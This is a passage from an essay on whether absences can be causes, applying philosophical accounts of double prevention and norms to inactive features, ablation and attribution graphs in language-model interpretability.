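| Jack is slow and far away, Peter pushes him on purpose | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Peter does the same thing in the last two versions, but Mike's lead over him is three times as large when Jack is unlikely to succeed. In a second experiment, with about 2,000 people and five new stories, participants often rated the double preventer above the productive cause. In one story, a barista secretly gives decaffeinated coffee to a man whose paperwork makes him tired. When the preventer was routine, as when the man drank coffee every day, double preventers averaged 0.82 and productive causes 0.67. When it was unusual, the two were about equal, although results varied widely between stories. If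 people judge neural networks in the same way, they should be more willing to call recognition a cause in a model that normally refuses.

The order of events also affects people's causal ratings. Thanawala and Erb's *Revisiting Causal Pluralism* reports two experiments, with 400 and 450 people, that went against the predictions of Lombrozo's account. In their 2024 paper of the same title, Anna puts a package on a conveyor belt, Brad turns on a scanner that would stop the package, and Clara disconnects the scanner. Quillien, O'Neill and Henne's *A counterfactual explanation for recency effects in double prevention scenarios* reanalyses the ratings. People rated Clara above Anna when Clara acted last, and below Anna when Clara acted first.

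These results partly support Skow, because Clara seems more of a cause when the scanner is already on and the package is on its way. But the scanner does not seem to have stopped the package yet in any version, so by Skow's strict rule Clara always blocks the scanner and is never a cause. Quillien and colleagues argue instead that the pattern arises because people more easily imagine recent events going differently. A model with this assumption reproduced which character people preferred in all four orders.

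Such experiments can test Woodward's claim about how people judge, or show how users would understand an explanation that calls recognition a cause. They are weaker evidence for Skow's claim about what causation is, which assumes that people's judgments are largely correct. In Lombrozo's experiment with nervous slips, about nine in ten people knew that the outcome depended on the double preventer, whether the act was deliberate or a slip. They still rated it lower when it was a slip. People can therefore agree on what depends on what and disagree about what to call a cause, so a survey cannot replace ablating recognition in the model.

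## Choosing among millions of inactive features

A gardener stops watering some plants and they die. They would have lived if he had watered them, so on the dependence view his failure to water them is a cause of their death. But they would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, so her failure is a cause too. A theory that allows absences to be causes therefore seems to allow far too many, which is known as the problem of profligate causation. The problem is larger for a dictionary with millions of inactive features.

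### Neighbours, koalas and promises

In *Causing and Nothingness*, Beebee (2004) uses the problem to argue that absences are never causes. Flora waters her neighbour's orchids as a favour, then stops, and they die. People blame her failure to water them, but not the same failure by everyone else who could have. They may single out Flora's failure because it was unusual, but an absence need not be unusual to seem like a cause. A man who ignores his dog's eye infection seems to be a cause of its blindness even if he has always neglected the dog. Beebee concludes that people count an absence as a cause when the outcome depends on it and it is either abnormal or breaks a moral, legal or other norm.

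She accepts this as a description of how people talk but not as a theory of causation, because it would make causal facts depend on human standards. Those standards are also often unclear. If Flora always does favours for her neighbours and always gives them up after a month, her stopping on day thirty could count as either normal or abnormal.

Beebee also considers a version without norms, on which an absence counts as a cause only if the missing event happens in a possible world reasonably close to the actual one. She argues that any cut-off for "reasonably close" would be arbitrary. This version also seems to excuse the most negligent people. If an owner would never consider calling a vet, the worlds in which he calls one are too distant for his failure to call to count as a cause.

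In Beebee's view, absences can explain events even though they don't cause them. "The orchids died because Flora did not water them" is true because it tells us how things would have gone if she had. The same sentence about a stranger abroad is also true, but hardly anyone would find it a useful explanation. Beebee admits that her opponents can say much the same about causes: they can count all these absences as causes but mention only a few. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* (2024) argues that there is no good reason to deny that absences are causes, and rejects appeals to physicalism and to positing fewer kinds of thing.

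McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, presents a dilemma: either no omission causes anything, or far more omissions are causes than anyone supposes. McGrath finds both options unacceptable. In the paper's example, Barry promises to water Alice's plant but doesn't, and it dies. Carlos, in Australia, has never heard of the plant. If asked, people sincerely deny that Carlos was a cause, rather than merely leaving him out of the story. McGrath also objects that if people called omissions causes only because they confuse causing with explaining, they should blame Carlos too, since his omission explains the death as well as Barry's does. Beebee (2004) answers that people mistake an unhelpful explanation for a false one.

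McGrath proposes that an omission causes an event if the omitted act would have been a normal preventer of that event. An act is normal in this sense if it is supposed to happen by some standard that applies to the situation. The standard may come from a promise, the design of an alarm clock, the biology of a heart or a regular habit. What is normal can be uncommon. Tadpoles are supposed to become frogs, though most get eaten first. Standards can also conflict. A lobster in a fishmonger's tank is where it should be by the shop's standard but not by the biological one. The omitted act only has to be normal by one applicable standard, so a habitual liar's broken promise still counts as a cause of the plant's death.

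*Cause by Omission and Norm* (Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard, 2016) found that people's judgments largely follow this pattern. In one experiment, 58 people read about a ball game in which Zach fails to warn a teammate about an opponent, who then knocks the teammate out of the game. When the rules allowed the two to talk, 72% agreed that Zach's silence caused this. When the rules forbade it, 24% agreed, although the outcome depended on his silence in both versions. In another experiment, Kate and a coworker fail to oil a machine. Kate's failure counted as a cause for 92% of participants when she was the official backup and for 21% when nobody expected her to do it.

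*Absence and Abnormality* uses a second kind of revolver, the double-action, to show that double prevention is a problem for McGrath's proposal. Pulling the trigger both cocks and releases the hammer. The sear could stop the shot only by malfunctioning, so it is not a normal preventer, yet its release still seems to cause the gun to fire. A famous name may work like this trigger if it both pushes the model towards refusing and activates the recognition that cancels the push. R could then block the answer only if something went wrong, so McGrath's test would exclude R's inactivity as a cause, even though recognition releases the answer through that inactivity.

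### Ranking causes

Some philosophers use norms to rank causes without excluding any. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, suggest that norms influence causal judgments by affecting which alternatives people consider relevant. In an experiment that supports this, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving her with none when she later needs one. Only the assistants are allowed to take pens. Henne and colleagues report that participants overwhelmingly named the professor as the cause.

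Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, add a ranking of possible worlds by normality to structural equations, so that one event can be more of a cause than another. The ranking also explains how people can agree on the facts and still disagree about causes. If flowers die in hot weather while a neighbour neglects them, their death depends on both the heat and the neglect, and the two have the same role in the equations. Philosophers who blame only the heat and those who also blame the neighbour can accept the same equations but rank the worlds differently.

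### The scale of the problem in a dictionary

When about a hundred of 30 million features are active at each token, a 20-token prompt has 600 million combinations of feature and position, of which only about 2,000 are active. The total also depends on the dictionary size researchers choose. Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries with 300,000 to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a hundredfold range for the same model.

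Forcing on almost any of the inactive features strongly enough might change the output. Suppose the chosen token leads a rival by m, and each unit of a feature's activity raises the rival's score by s relative to the chosen token's. If the effects simply add up, the output changes when

activity > m ÷ s

With a lead of 5 and an s of 0.01, the feature's activity would have to exceed 500. Any feature could change the output if it were active enough, except one that raises no other token more than the chosen one. These results are calculated rather than measured, and real networks can resist such amplification, as they did when Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstention-promoting components.

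### Five ways to narrow the list

These philosophers don't write about dictionaries of features, so using their ideas to choose among inactive features extends those ideas. Adding two features to the toy circuit helps to compare the options. L is a feature for writing in Korean, which adds 2L to the score of a Korean word and has an activity of about 4 when on. G is a feature for medieval pottery, which adds 0.01G to the score of an unrelated word and never exceeds 4. Both are inactive on the Jordan question, where K is 3, R is 0 and the answer scores 5. On the Batkin question, K is 0 and the apology scores highest.

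| Filter | R silent for Jordan | K silent for Batkin | L silent for Jordan | G silent for Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active on the same question about the other man | admitted | admitted | excluded | excluded |
| Changes the output at its usual strength | admitted | admitted | admitted | excluded |
| Often active on similar questions | admitted | admitted | excluded | excluded |
| Suppressed, not merely undriven | admitted | excluded | excluded | excluded |
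| Part of a circuit that training selected for such questions | probably admitted | probably admitted | excluded | excluded |

A researcher can narrow the candidates to features that are active on a matched prompt. Lindsey and colleagues in effect did this when they traced the "can't answer" features on the Jordan question, since those features had been active for Batkin. The candidates depend on which prompt is chosen. If a researcher compares Jordan with another famous athlete, R is inactive on both questions and drops out. If the researcher instead asks about Jordan in Korean, L becomes a candidate. Different comparisons help explain different things, such as why the model answered instead of apologising, or why it answered in English. This is harmless as long as the researcher states the comparison. A matched prompt can also activate features unrelated to the output, such as one for the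 letters "Bat", so the researcher still has to check that activating a candidate would change the response.

An inactive feature passes the **usual strength** test if it could change the output at a strength it normally reaches. R passes because it reaches 4 on questions about unfamiliar names and needs only 2.5 to bring back the apology. G fails because it would need to exceed 500. But L also passes, because at 4 it gives a Korean word a score of 8. Beebee has a similar example of a geranium that survives the winter partly because no hungry koala came by. A limit on strength doesn't rule out the koala, since one with an ordinary appetite would have eaten the geranium.

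A strict limit can also exclude too much. The interventions on Claude had to be very strong, so the absence of any one recognition feature might fail the test in the Batkin case. Suppose ten recognition features each subtract 0.2 from R per unit of activity. Activating one of them at 3 lowers R from 4 to 3.4, and the apology still scores higher than the answer, 6.8 to 5. Activating all ten at 1 lowers R to 2, and the answer then scores higher, 5 to 4. Testing features in groups would detect this combined effect, but 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, so the researcher needs some independent reason to group features together, such as similar labels.

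**Frequency in similar contexts.** Suppose that of 100 questions about athletes, 70 concern famous names and 30 concern unfamiliar ones. K is active on the 70, R on the 30 and L on none. With a cut-off of 10 questions, K and R pass. If only 5 of the questions concerned unfamiliar names, R would fail, although the network would be the same. Beebee objects to such cut-offs as arbitrary. Ranking absences by frequency, an approach similar to Halpern and Hitchcock's, removes the cut-off but still requires choosing which contexts count as similar. For example, the known-entity feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 is rare in ordinary text but common on famous names, so its rank depends on this choice.

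How often a feature is inactive is a particularly poor guide to safety failures. Suppose a model writes an advertisement for mixing bleach and ammonia because its feature for that danger was inactive. If the feature is inactive on nearly all such requests, a filter based on frequency would exclude it because its inactivity is normal. By the same standard, an owner who always neglects his dog would not be to blame for neglecting it.

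**Suppression.** A feature may be inactive because nothing drove it or because other features cancelled its positive input. In an attribution graph, a feature's input is the sum of the contributions from earlier features, so a researcher can total the positive and negative contributions to an inactive feature separately. For R on the Jordan question, the totals are 4 and −6. R would be active without the negative contributions, so it is suppressed. L has almost no positive input, so it is undriven.

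This filter needs no comparison prompt and finds the inactive preventers that matter in double prevention. But it excludes the absence of recognition for Batkin, because the name fails to activate K and nothing suppresses it. A researcher who used only this filter could explain the answer about Jordan but could not include the missing recognition when explaining the apology. In a model that attempts to answer by default, nothing may drive the refusal feature on the Jordan question, in which case the filter would exclude that feature too.

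Whether an inactive feature counts as suppressed or undriven can also depend on the notation. If N, the unfamiliarity variable, replaces K, R's total for Jordan is −2, with no positive input to cancel, so R looks undriven. Ameisen and colleagues report that interference makes the raw weights between features hard to interpret, so some features may count as suppressed only because of accidental connections that serve no function.

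**Selection by training.** If training strengthened the inhibition of R because it led to better replies, R and K belong to a circuit with a function. Training also selected L, but for replying in Korean, so this filter excludes L only if the function must concern questions like this one. The investigator decides how narrowly to describe the function. This filter needs the most evidence, because running the finished model once cannot show why training produced a connection.

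A matched prompt and usual strength are probably the most useful combination for investigating a particular reply. Together they exclude L and G while keeping both absences in the known-entity case. Suppression adds information about how a feature became inactive, but requiring it of every absent cause would be a mistake.

### Three meanings of "default"

Several of these filters depend on what a network does normally, or by default. In a network, "default" has at least three meanings.

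"Default" can mean what a unit does when nothing else acts on it, which depends on its built-in constant, or bias. If the 4 in the toy circuit were a bias, R's default in this sense would be 4. It can also mean the most frequent state, which is zero for almost every feature because so few are active at once. Finally, it can mean the behaviour the developers intended, such as apologising when the model doesn't know the answer and answering when it does.

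These meanings conflict even in a simple case. Suppose the 4 is a bias, 95 of every 100 questions are about famous names, and recognition turns R off on all of those. One of those questions is about Karpathy's papers, and the model answers it falsely.

| Question and state of R | Bias-driven default | Most frequent state | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, R silent | departs | conforms | conforms |
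| Karpathy, R silent | departs | conforms | departs |
| Batkin, R active | conforms | departs | conforms |

If only departures from the default can be causes, R's inactivity causes the correct answer about Jordan only when "default" is meant in the bias sense. It causes the false answer about Karpathy when the default is defined by bias or by the developers' standard, but not when it is defined by frequency. Lindsey and colleagues' evidence that refusal is the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku is closest to the bias sense. It concerns what the "can't answer" features do unless something suppresses them, and does not imply that the model refuses most questions.

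For McGrath, any one of these standards is enough. That makes sense for a broken promise, but it is risky with millions of features. L is usually active when someone writes in Korean, and a determined investigator could probably find some regularity that makes almost any feature's inactivity look abnormal. Her proposal needs a limit on which standards the situation itself provides, and it is unclear what would set that limit for a network.

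### Do norms make causation subjective?

Developers can change the intended behaviour by rewriting a policy, without changing the model's weights. If they decided that the model should guess whenever it recognises a name, R's inactivity on the Karpathy question would no longer violate their standard. It seems odd that rewriting a policy could change what caused a reply the model had already given. Kistler lists objectivity among the central features of the ordinary concept of causation, meaning that whether one thing causes another does not depend on observers or on anyone who wants an explanation.

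McGrath replies that standards need not come from people. Hearts were supposed to pump blood before anyone thought they should, and where it regularly rains in April, rain is normal for that month. This reply may help with the bias-driven and statistical senses of "default", which researchers can measure, but it does not help with intended behaviour, which by definition comes from people.

A better reply draws on Halpern and Hitchcock, who hold that once someone has chosen suitable variables, there should be an objective fact about which equations describe the effects of interventions. People then use norms to select among dependences that exist whatever the norms are. No policy can make the output depend on whether G is 0 or 4, since G at 4 adds only 0.04 to an unrelated word's score. Two researchers who rank causes differently can still agree on the result of every ablation.

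This reply keeps the dependences objective, but which of them count as causes is still relative to a standard. Someone who wants that to be objective too must either accept every absence on which the output depends as a cause or follow Beebee and reject them all. The reply also applies only once the variables have been chosen, which in a neural network includes choosing the dictionary of features.

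The remaining relativity matters less if the label has a practical purpose. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people don't need the concept of an actual cause to predict events or make rational decisions. On their view, as Henne and colleagues describe it, the purpose of causal judgments is to help people intervene in the world. An engineer who wants to prevent false answers has a good reason to single out R's inactivity on the Karpathy question, and a user who wonders why a reply was in English has a good reason to single out L's. Each should state the contrast so that others can test the claim. For example, "The model answered about Jordan because R was at 0 rather than 4, its level for Batkin" implies that raising R to 4 will bring back the apology, by 8 to 5.

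## When is a feature absent?

To say that the model answered because R was at 0 is to treat R's zero as an absence. Whether it is one depends on the choice of variables. In the toy circuit, replace R by a "can answer" variable C:

C = 4 − R = min(4, 2K)

Then replace the two scores by the answer's lead over the apology, M:

M = 5 − 2R = 2C − 3

| K | R | C | M | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | −3 | apology |
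| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | answer |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 | answer |

K now excites C, and C excites M, so the double prevention has become a chain of two excitations. The model still responds to every question as before. At K = 3, C is now fully active and excites M, whereas before it was a silent preventer.

Reversing the sign of a variable in the middle of a path also reverses the signs of its connections on both sides. K raises M in either notation, because two inhibitions in a row have the same net effect as two excitations. The path runs through a preventer only in the notation with two inhibitions.

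None of the philosophers discussed so far considers this recoding. On the dependence view, K is a cause in both notations, but Dowe and Skow need to know whether K acts by stopping a preventer, so they need a reason to prefer R to C.

### Reasons to prefer one coding

One reason could come from the network's own nonlinearity. A ReLU unit has a floor at zero and no ceiling. R has this form, but C has a ceiling of 4, so a network of ReLU units needs two of them to compute it:

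min(4, 2K) = max(0, 2K) − max(0, 2K − 4)

If R is a real unit, an engineer can also delete it, in which case the apology loses its score and the model always answers. If the network had a unit for C instead, deleting that unit would leave M at −3, and the model would always apologise. So for real units, zero has a meaning that does not depend on notation, because a unit at zero has the same effect as a deleted one.

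This argument is weaker for the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because they belong to a dictionary that the model doesn't use when it runs. Many language models also use activation functions that are smoother than ReLU and rarely output exactly zero.

Sparsity gives a reason that does apply to dictionaries. Suppose that 1,000 passages include 100 questions, 5 of them about unfamiliar names. Nothing activates R when there is no question, so R is 0 and C, defined as 4 − R, is 4. If recognition is at least 2 for every famous name, R is active on 5 passages and C on 995. Training penalises active features, so it would favour R. But this preference depends on the texts. If every passage were a question about an unfamiliar name, training would favour C, because R would always be active and C never would.

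Some measures of sparsity also depend on the scale of the features. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) points out that rescaling the features can change a penalty on the sum of activations without changing the reconstruction. For example, halving every activation and doubling the length of every feature's direction halves the penalty. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the directions. Counting active features also avoids the problem, but the count still changes if someone replaces R with C.

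Energy use is less helpful for deciding when a feature is absent. A biological neuron uses energy to fire, which gives a physical basis for treating its silence as an absence. On a chip, zero is usually a stored number like any other. Software that skips zeros would save work, but where it did so would depend on which variable the programmer had chosen to store.

Researchers might be able to tell whether the inhibition began as the removal of an obstacle by comparing saved copies of a model from different stages of training. If questions already pushed R before K had any effect on it, they would have good reason to describe K as removing an existing obstacle. If both connections developed together, the comparison would give no reason to prefer either notation.

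### Just below the threshold and far below it

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku uses JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues adopted for sparse autoencoders. This is the rule described earlier, which gives zero up to a feature's threshold and the input itself above it. With a threshold of 1, inputs of 1.01, 0.99 and −50 give activations of 1.01, 0 and 0. An ordinary ReLU would give 0.99 for the second. The threshold removes false activations, which can occur because a feature's input can be slightly positive even when its concept is missing. Subtracting a constant from every input would also remove them, but it would make genuine activations too small.

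Training sets a separate threshold for each feature by balancing reconstruction error against a fixed penalty, λ, for every active feature. According to the formula that Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive, training places each threshold where activating the feature reduces the error by about λ on average. Researchers choose λ, and if they raise it, a weakly active feature can become inactive without any change in the language model.

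A real unit and a dictionary feature differ below the threshold. R's input is −0.2 at K = 2.1 and −2 at K = 3. If R is a real unit, later units receive zero from it in both cases. But setting a dictionary feature to zero in the dictionary's output does not remove anything from the model. If a feature's input is 0.99 and its threshold is 1, the feature is zero, but the model's activations may still contain a weak version of the concept that later layers can use.

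How far a unit is below its threshold still affects what would have happened otherwise, because a unit further below needs more added input to change the outcome. The apology returns only if R exceeds 2.5, which would take more than 2.7 of extra input at K = 2.1 and more than 4.5 at K = 3.

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, argue that large negative inputs are a poor guide to what inhibition is for, because ReLU sets all negative inputs to zero. They looked for images that both excite and inhibit a feature in a vision model. For example, a curve in one place can excite a curve detector while a differently oriented curve elsewhere inhibits it. Without the negative weights, the feature would wrongly activate on such images. But the same pattern can arise when a network cancels interference between unrelated features, so it does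 not prove that the inhibition is related to what the feature detects.

A strongly negative input can also have little to do with the text. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits a feature's input into two parts:

input = fixed shift + signal from this text

The paper defines the shift as the feature's response to the average activation. If the shift is −5 and the signal is +4, the feature's input is −1, even though the text raised it. A researcher who saw only the −1 might wrongly conclude that something in the text had suppressed the feature.

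This matters for *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026), which compared the features active on a noun, such as "shovel", before and after adding up to five adjectives, such as "yellow". The changes in the active set did not match people's judgments of how much the concept had changed. One might expect the noun's features to stay active while new ones join them, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The paper sorted the lost features by input, interpreting values near zero as weak alignment with the text and strongly negative ones as suppression. Subtracting each feature's fixed shift would make that interpretation safer.

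Some dictionaries use a ranking instead of thresholds. A TopK dictionary keeps only the k features with the highest inputs, so a feature can drop out because another feature's input rose above its own. This can look like inhibition even if the two features have no connection in the model.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often features of GPT-2 stayed active when a text was paraphrased in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. For rare features, the average fell from 64.5% to 49.7% when k, the limit on active features, rose from 32 to 128. They attribute this to a larger k leaving more features with almost equal inputs near the cutoff, where a small change in wording can reorder them. Among active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it. Some of these losses may be correct, since a feature can track the wording that the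 paraphrase changed.

### Holes in a dictionary

A feature can be inactive because another feature already includes its direction. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a "U.S. cities" feature that is inactive on New York and Los Angeles. The dictionary could represent New York with two active features, one for U.S. cities and one for New York. Including the U.S.-city direction in the New York feature gives an equally good reconstruction with only one active feature, so the general feature can stay inactive.

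Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption. They reproduced it with four artificial concepts. The dictionary learned one feature for each concept when the concepts occurred independently. The researchers then changed the data so that one concept occurred only with another, and the feature for the more general concept became inactive whenever the more specific concept was present.

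In Gemma 2 2B, one feature was active on most words starting with S but silent on "short", where a feature for the word itself was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had only about a fifth as much in common with the S direction as the first feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature greatly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but ablating it had no significant effect once its S component had been removed. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the dictionary's main feature for it was at zero.

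Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, also describes partial absorption, in which the general feature is still weakly active and more specific features make up the difference.

Absorption could mislead a study of recognition. Suppose a Michael Jordan feature absorbed the known-entity direction. K would then be 0 on the Jordan question, but the Jordan feature would still inhibit R. A researcher would see the model answer without apparent recognition, and ablating K would change nothing because it was already 0. The model would still recognize Jordan, but the dictionary's K feature would fail to capture it.

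Feature splitting also creates absences. A smaller dictionary may have one feature for words starting with L, while a larger one has separate features for capital and lowercase L, each inactive on words that activate the other. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar problem with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". No single feature was active on all of them, and features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Grouping related features avoids mistaking an inactive feature for a missing concept, but someone has to decide which features belong together.

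The dictionary may also miss a concept altogether. A model's activation is the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error:

x = reconstruction + error

A concept can be represented in the error even when no feature for it is active. Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for password-stealing software written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but the attribution graph at the scrambled words was almost entirely error, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The lack of a danger feature does not show that the model failed to detect the danger.

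In all of these cases, researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen concept directly in the model's activations. Chanin and colleagues found that probes identified first letters better than the corresponding dictionary features. If a probe detects recognition while K is 0, the dictionary has probably missed something present in the model. However, a probe can detect information that the model does not use, so researchers still have to intervene on the probe's direction to test whether the model uses it.

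### Features with two signs

Most dictionaries allow only positive activations, so they need two features to represent opposite ends of an axis. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) proposes a dictionary that keeps the k activations farthest from zero, positive or negative. In one example, a feature is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". An ordinary dictionary would represent "woman" with an active "woman" feature and an inactive "man" feature, while the signed dictionary represents it with one active feature and no relevant absence.

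A signed dictionary could change how we describe the Batkin question. Suppose a familiarity feature is +2 for Jordan, −2 for Batkin and 0 for text without a name. Batkin would then produce negative activity, and zero would mean that there was no name to recognize. The variable K, by contrast, is zero both for an unfamiliar name and for no name at all.

The known-entity and unknown-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 might be two ends of one such axis. Comparing their directions would be a simple test. If the directions are nearly opposite, one signed feature could replace both. Otherwise, the model may represent unfamiliarity as something more than the absence of familiarity.

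It is unclear whether signed dictionaries generally describe models better. In four language models, Zhu and colleagues found that signed dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors than two unsigned methods at most levels of sparsity. But *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AbsTopK reconstructed activations worse than TopK in a small language model and a vision model, possibly because of differences in training. Many concepts may also have no natural opposite. In the first layer of a vision model, Hamblin and colleagues found that the most inhibiting images looked like colour-reversed versions of the most exciting ones. In later layers, the pairing seemed arbitrary, and people could not learn to predict one kind of image from the other.

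Dense features are active on a large share of tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries tended to have more features active on over 10% of tokens than an alternative design did, although these made up fewer than 0.06% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000. The dense features were also harder to interpret. If a feature is active on 95% of tokens, learning that it is inactive on a given token provides log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 4.3 bits of information, while learning that it is active provides only about 0.07. C would be a feature of this kind in the 1,000 passages above. Some dense features might therefore be easier to understand through the texts on which they are inactive.

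### What "without the feature" means

To test whether a feature matters, a researcher has to choose a value to replace it with. Setting the feature to zero shows what would happen if it contributed nothing. Setting it to its mean shows how the output changes when the feature takes its average value instead of its value on this prompt. Resampled ablation uses the feature's value from another prompt, chosen at random, to test whether the output depends on this prompt's particular value.

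These choices can give different results. Suppose K is 1 for every famous name and 0 for every unfamiliar one, and a researcher ablates K on the Jordan question. The table gives the results for two collections of 100 questions.

| Replacement for K | 70 famous names | 80 famous names |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | apology wins, 8 to 5 | apology wins, 8 to 5 |
| Mean | K = 0.7, apology wins, 5.2 to 5 | K = 0.8, answer wins, 5 to 4.8 |
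| Resampled | apology in 30% of runs | apology in 20% of runs |

With mean ablation, adding ten famous names to the collection changes whether the answer counts as depending on K, even though the network and the Jordan question are the same in both columns. Mean ablation also sets K to 0.7 or 0.8, values that no question in the collection produces. Resampling always uses a value that some prompt produced, but that value may not fit with the other features active on the current prompt.

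Zero ablation has a different weakness, in that it is the only one of these tests whose result changes when C replaces R, as in the recoding at the start. On the Jordan question at K = 3, setting R to zero changes nothing, but setting C to zero makes M equal to −3, and the model apologises. The mean of C is always 4 minus the mean of R, so mean ablation gives the same output with either variable. Resampling also gives the same output with either one.

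The choice between zero and the mean often matters little for very sparse features. A feature with an activation of 4 on one token in 1,000 and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.004. The choice matters much more for dense features, which may never be zero in ordinary use. It also matters for a group of features that together describe something common, such as famous names in a collection of questions.

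Removing a feature does not necessarily remove the concept it represents, because the same information may remain elsewhere in the model. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated features in Geneformer, a model of gene activity in individual cells, by setting them to zero. Ablating three related features together had only about 59% of the effect predicted by adding their separate effects. Researchers also commonly leave the reconstruction error in place when they ablate a dictionary feature, so any part of the concept in the error remains.

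### When "inhibitory" means excitatory

Ablation can also cause confusion about signs. In an earlier experiment, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated 120 features in Geneformer and recorded 52,116 significant effects on later features (*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*). He called 80.1% of these connections "inhibitory" because ablating the source lowered the target's activity. Such connections would ordinarily be called excitatory, since the target was more active when the source was present. His own explanation is that the later features depended on information from the ablated ones.

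He called the other connections, about 20%, "excitatory" because ablating the source raised the target's activation. He attributes this rise to the target's release from suppression, but a source that suppresses its target is ordinarily called inhibitory. His results therefore suggest that most of the measured effects in Geneformer were excitatory in the ordinary sense, not that inhibition dominated.

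In the toy circuit at K = 1, ablating K raises R from 2 to 4 and lowers M from 1 to −3. Kendiukhov's convention would label K's effect on R "excitatory" and its effect on M "inhibitory", while ordinary usage reverses both labels. But even the ordinary label for K's effect on M doesn't distinguish double prevention from direct excitation of the answer, because ablating K would lower M in either case. To tell them apart, a researcher has to ablate K while holding R fixed.

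## Why attribution graphs miss inactive features

Ablating K while holding R fixed can reveal double prevention, but only if the researcher already suspects R. Attribution graphs help researchers find features to test without guessing. However, they include only active features, so at K = 3 the graph omits R and doesn't show why recognition matters.

### How researchers build a graph

A transformer alternates between attention heads and blocks of ordinary units. To build a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first make a replacement model, which uses dictionary features in place of the blocks of units. These features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the model's activations at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones.

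With the largest transcoder, the replacement for their small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add back the missing part at every layer as a constant error. They also fix how much each attention head attends to each token, and the factors by which each layer rescales its activations, at their values from the original run. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the two may respond differently when somebody changes a feature.

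Freezing makes the direct influence of one feature on another a simple product:

edge = source's activation × weight from source to target

The weight of an edge between two features is the sum of all the direct routes between them, including routes through frozen attention heads. A target's input, before its threshold is applied, is the sum of its incoming edge weights. The graph contains active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the most probable output tokens.

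Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the graph is pruned. The first step is to take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Multiplying these values along every path to the output then gives an estimate of each node's influence. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller while losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Setting negative edges to zero is an alternative to taking absolute values, but inhibitory edges would then add nothing to a node's estimated influence.

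### The missing edge at K = 3

The toy circuit has these edges at three levels of recognition:

| | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge from question to R | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Edge from K to R | 0 | −2 | −6 |
| R's activity | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Edge from R to apology | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The graph can show K's influence when K only weakens the refusal, but not when K stops it completely. At K = 1, K has a negative edge to R, and R has a positive edge to the apology, which would probably appear among the outputs because its probability is 27%. The graph can therefore show the double prevention. At K = 3, R's edge to the apology is 0 × 2 = 0, so the graph leaves out R and, with it, K's edge of −6. K has no other connections in this circuit, so it disappears too. The remaining graph shows the question activating the sports features and those features raising the answer's score. This is accurate,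 but a reader would conclude that recognition played no part.

When K = 0, as it is for Batkin, K's edge to R is 0 × −2 = 0. The graph therefore shows the question driving R, but not the absence of the recognition that would have inhibited R.

Local gradients have the same problem. A gradient measures how fast a score changes when a feature changes slightly. The apology's score is 8 − 4K when K is below 2 and zero when K is above 2, so the gradient is −4 at K = 1 and 0 at K = 3, where lowering K to 2.9 has no effect.

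Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, averages the gradient over a range and multiplies that average by the length of the range. If K goes from 0 to 3 while the question's push stays at 4, the average gradient is −8/3. Multiplying by 3 gives −8, the full drop in the apology's score. The method recovers K's influence but not R's, because R's actual value is zero and the range from zero to zero has no length.

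A linear model has no thresholds that hide inhibition. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) describes models that predict the next token by adding up contributions from several "senses" of each word, with weights that can be negative. Negative weights make up 45% of the total. In the linear versions, the calculated contributions matched the effects of removing them almost exactly. In a version with a block of nonlinear units, the median contribution was wrong by 43–48%. Most language models contain many such blocks, so this approach doesn't solve the problem for their graphs.

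Researchers still generally leave inactive features out. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for edges, includes only active features and removes edges close to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the formula for one feature's direct contribution to another, provided the second is active. One practical reason is memory. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory, and a graph with every inactive feature would be far larger.

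### Searching for suppressed features

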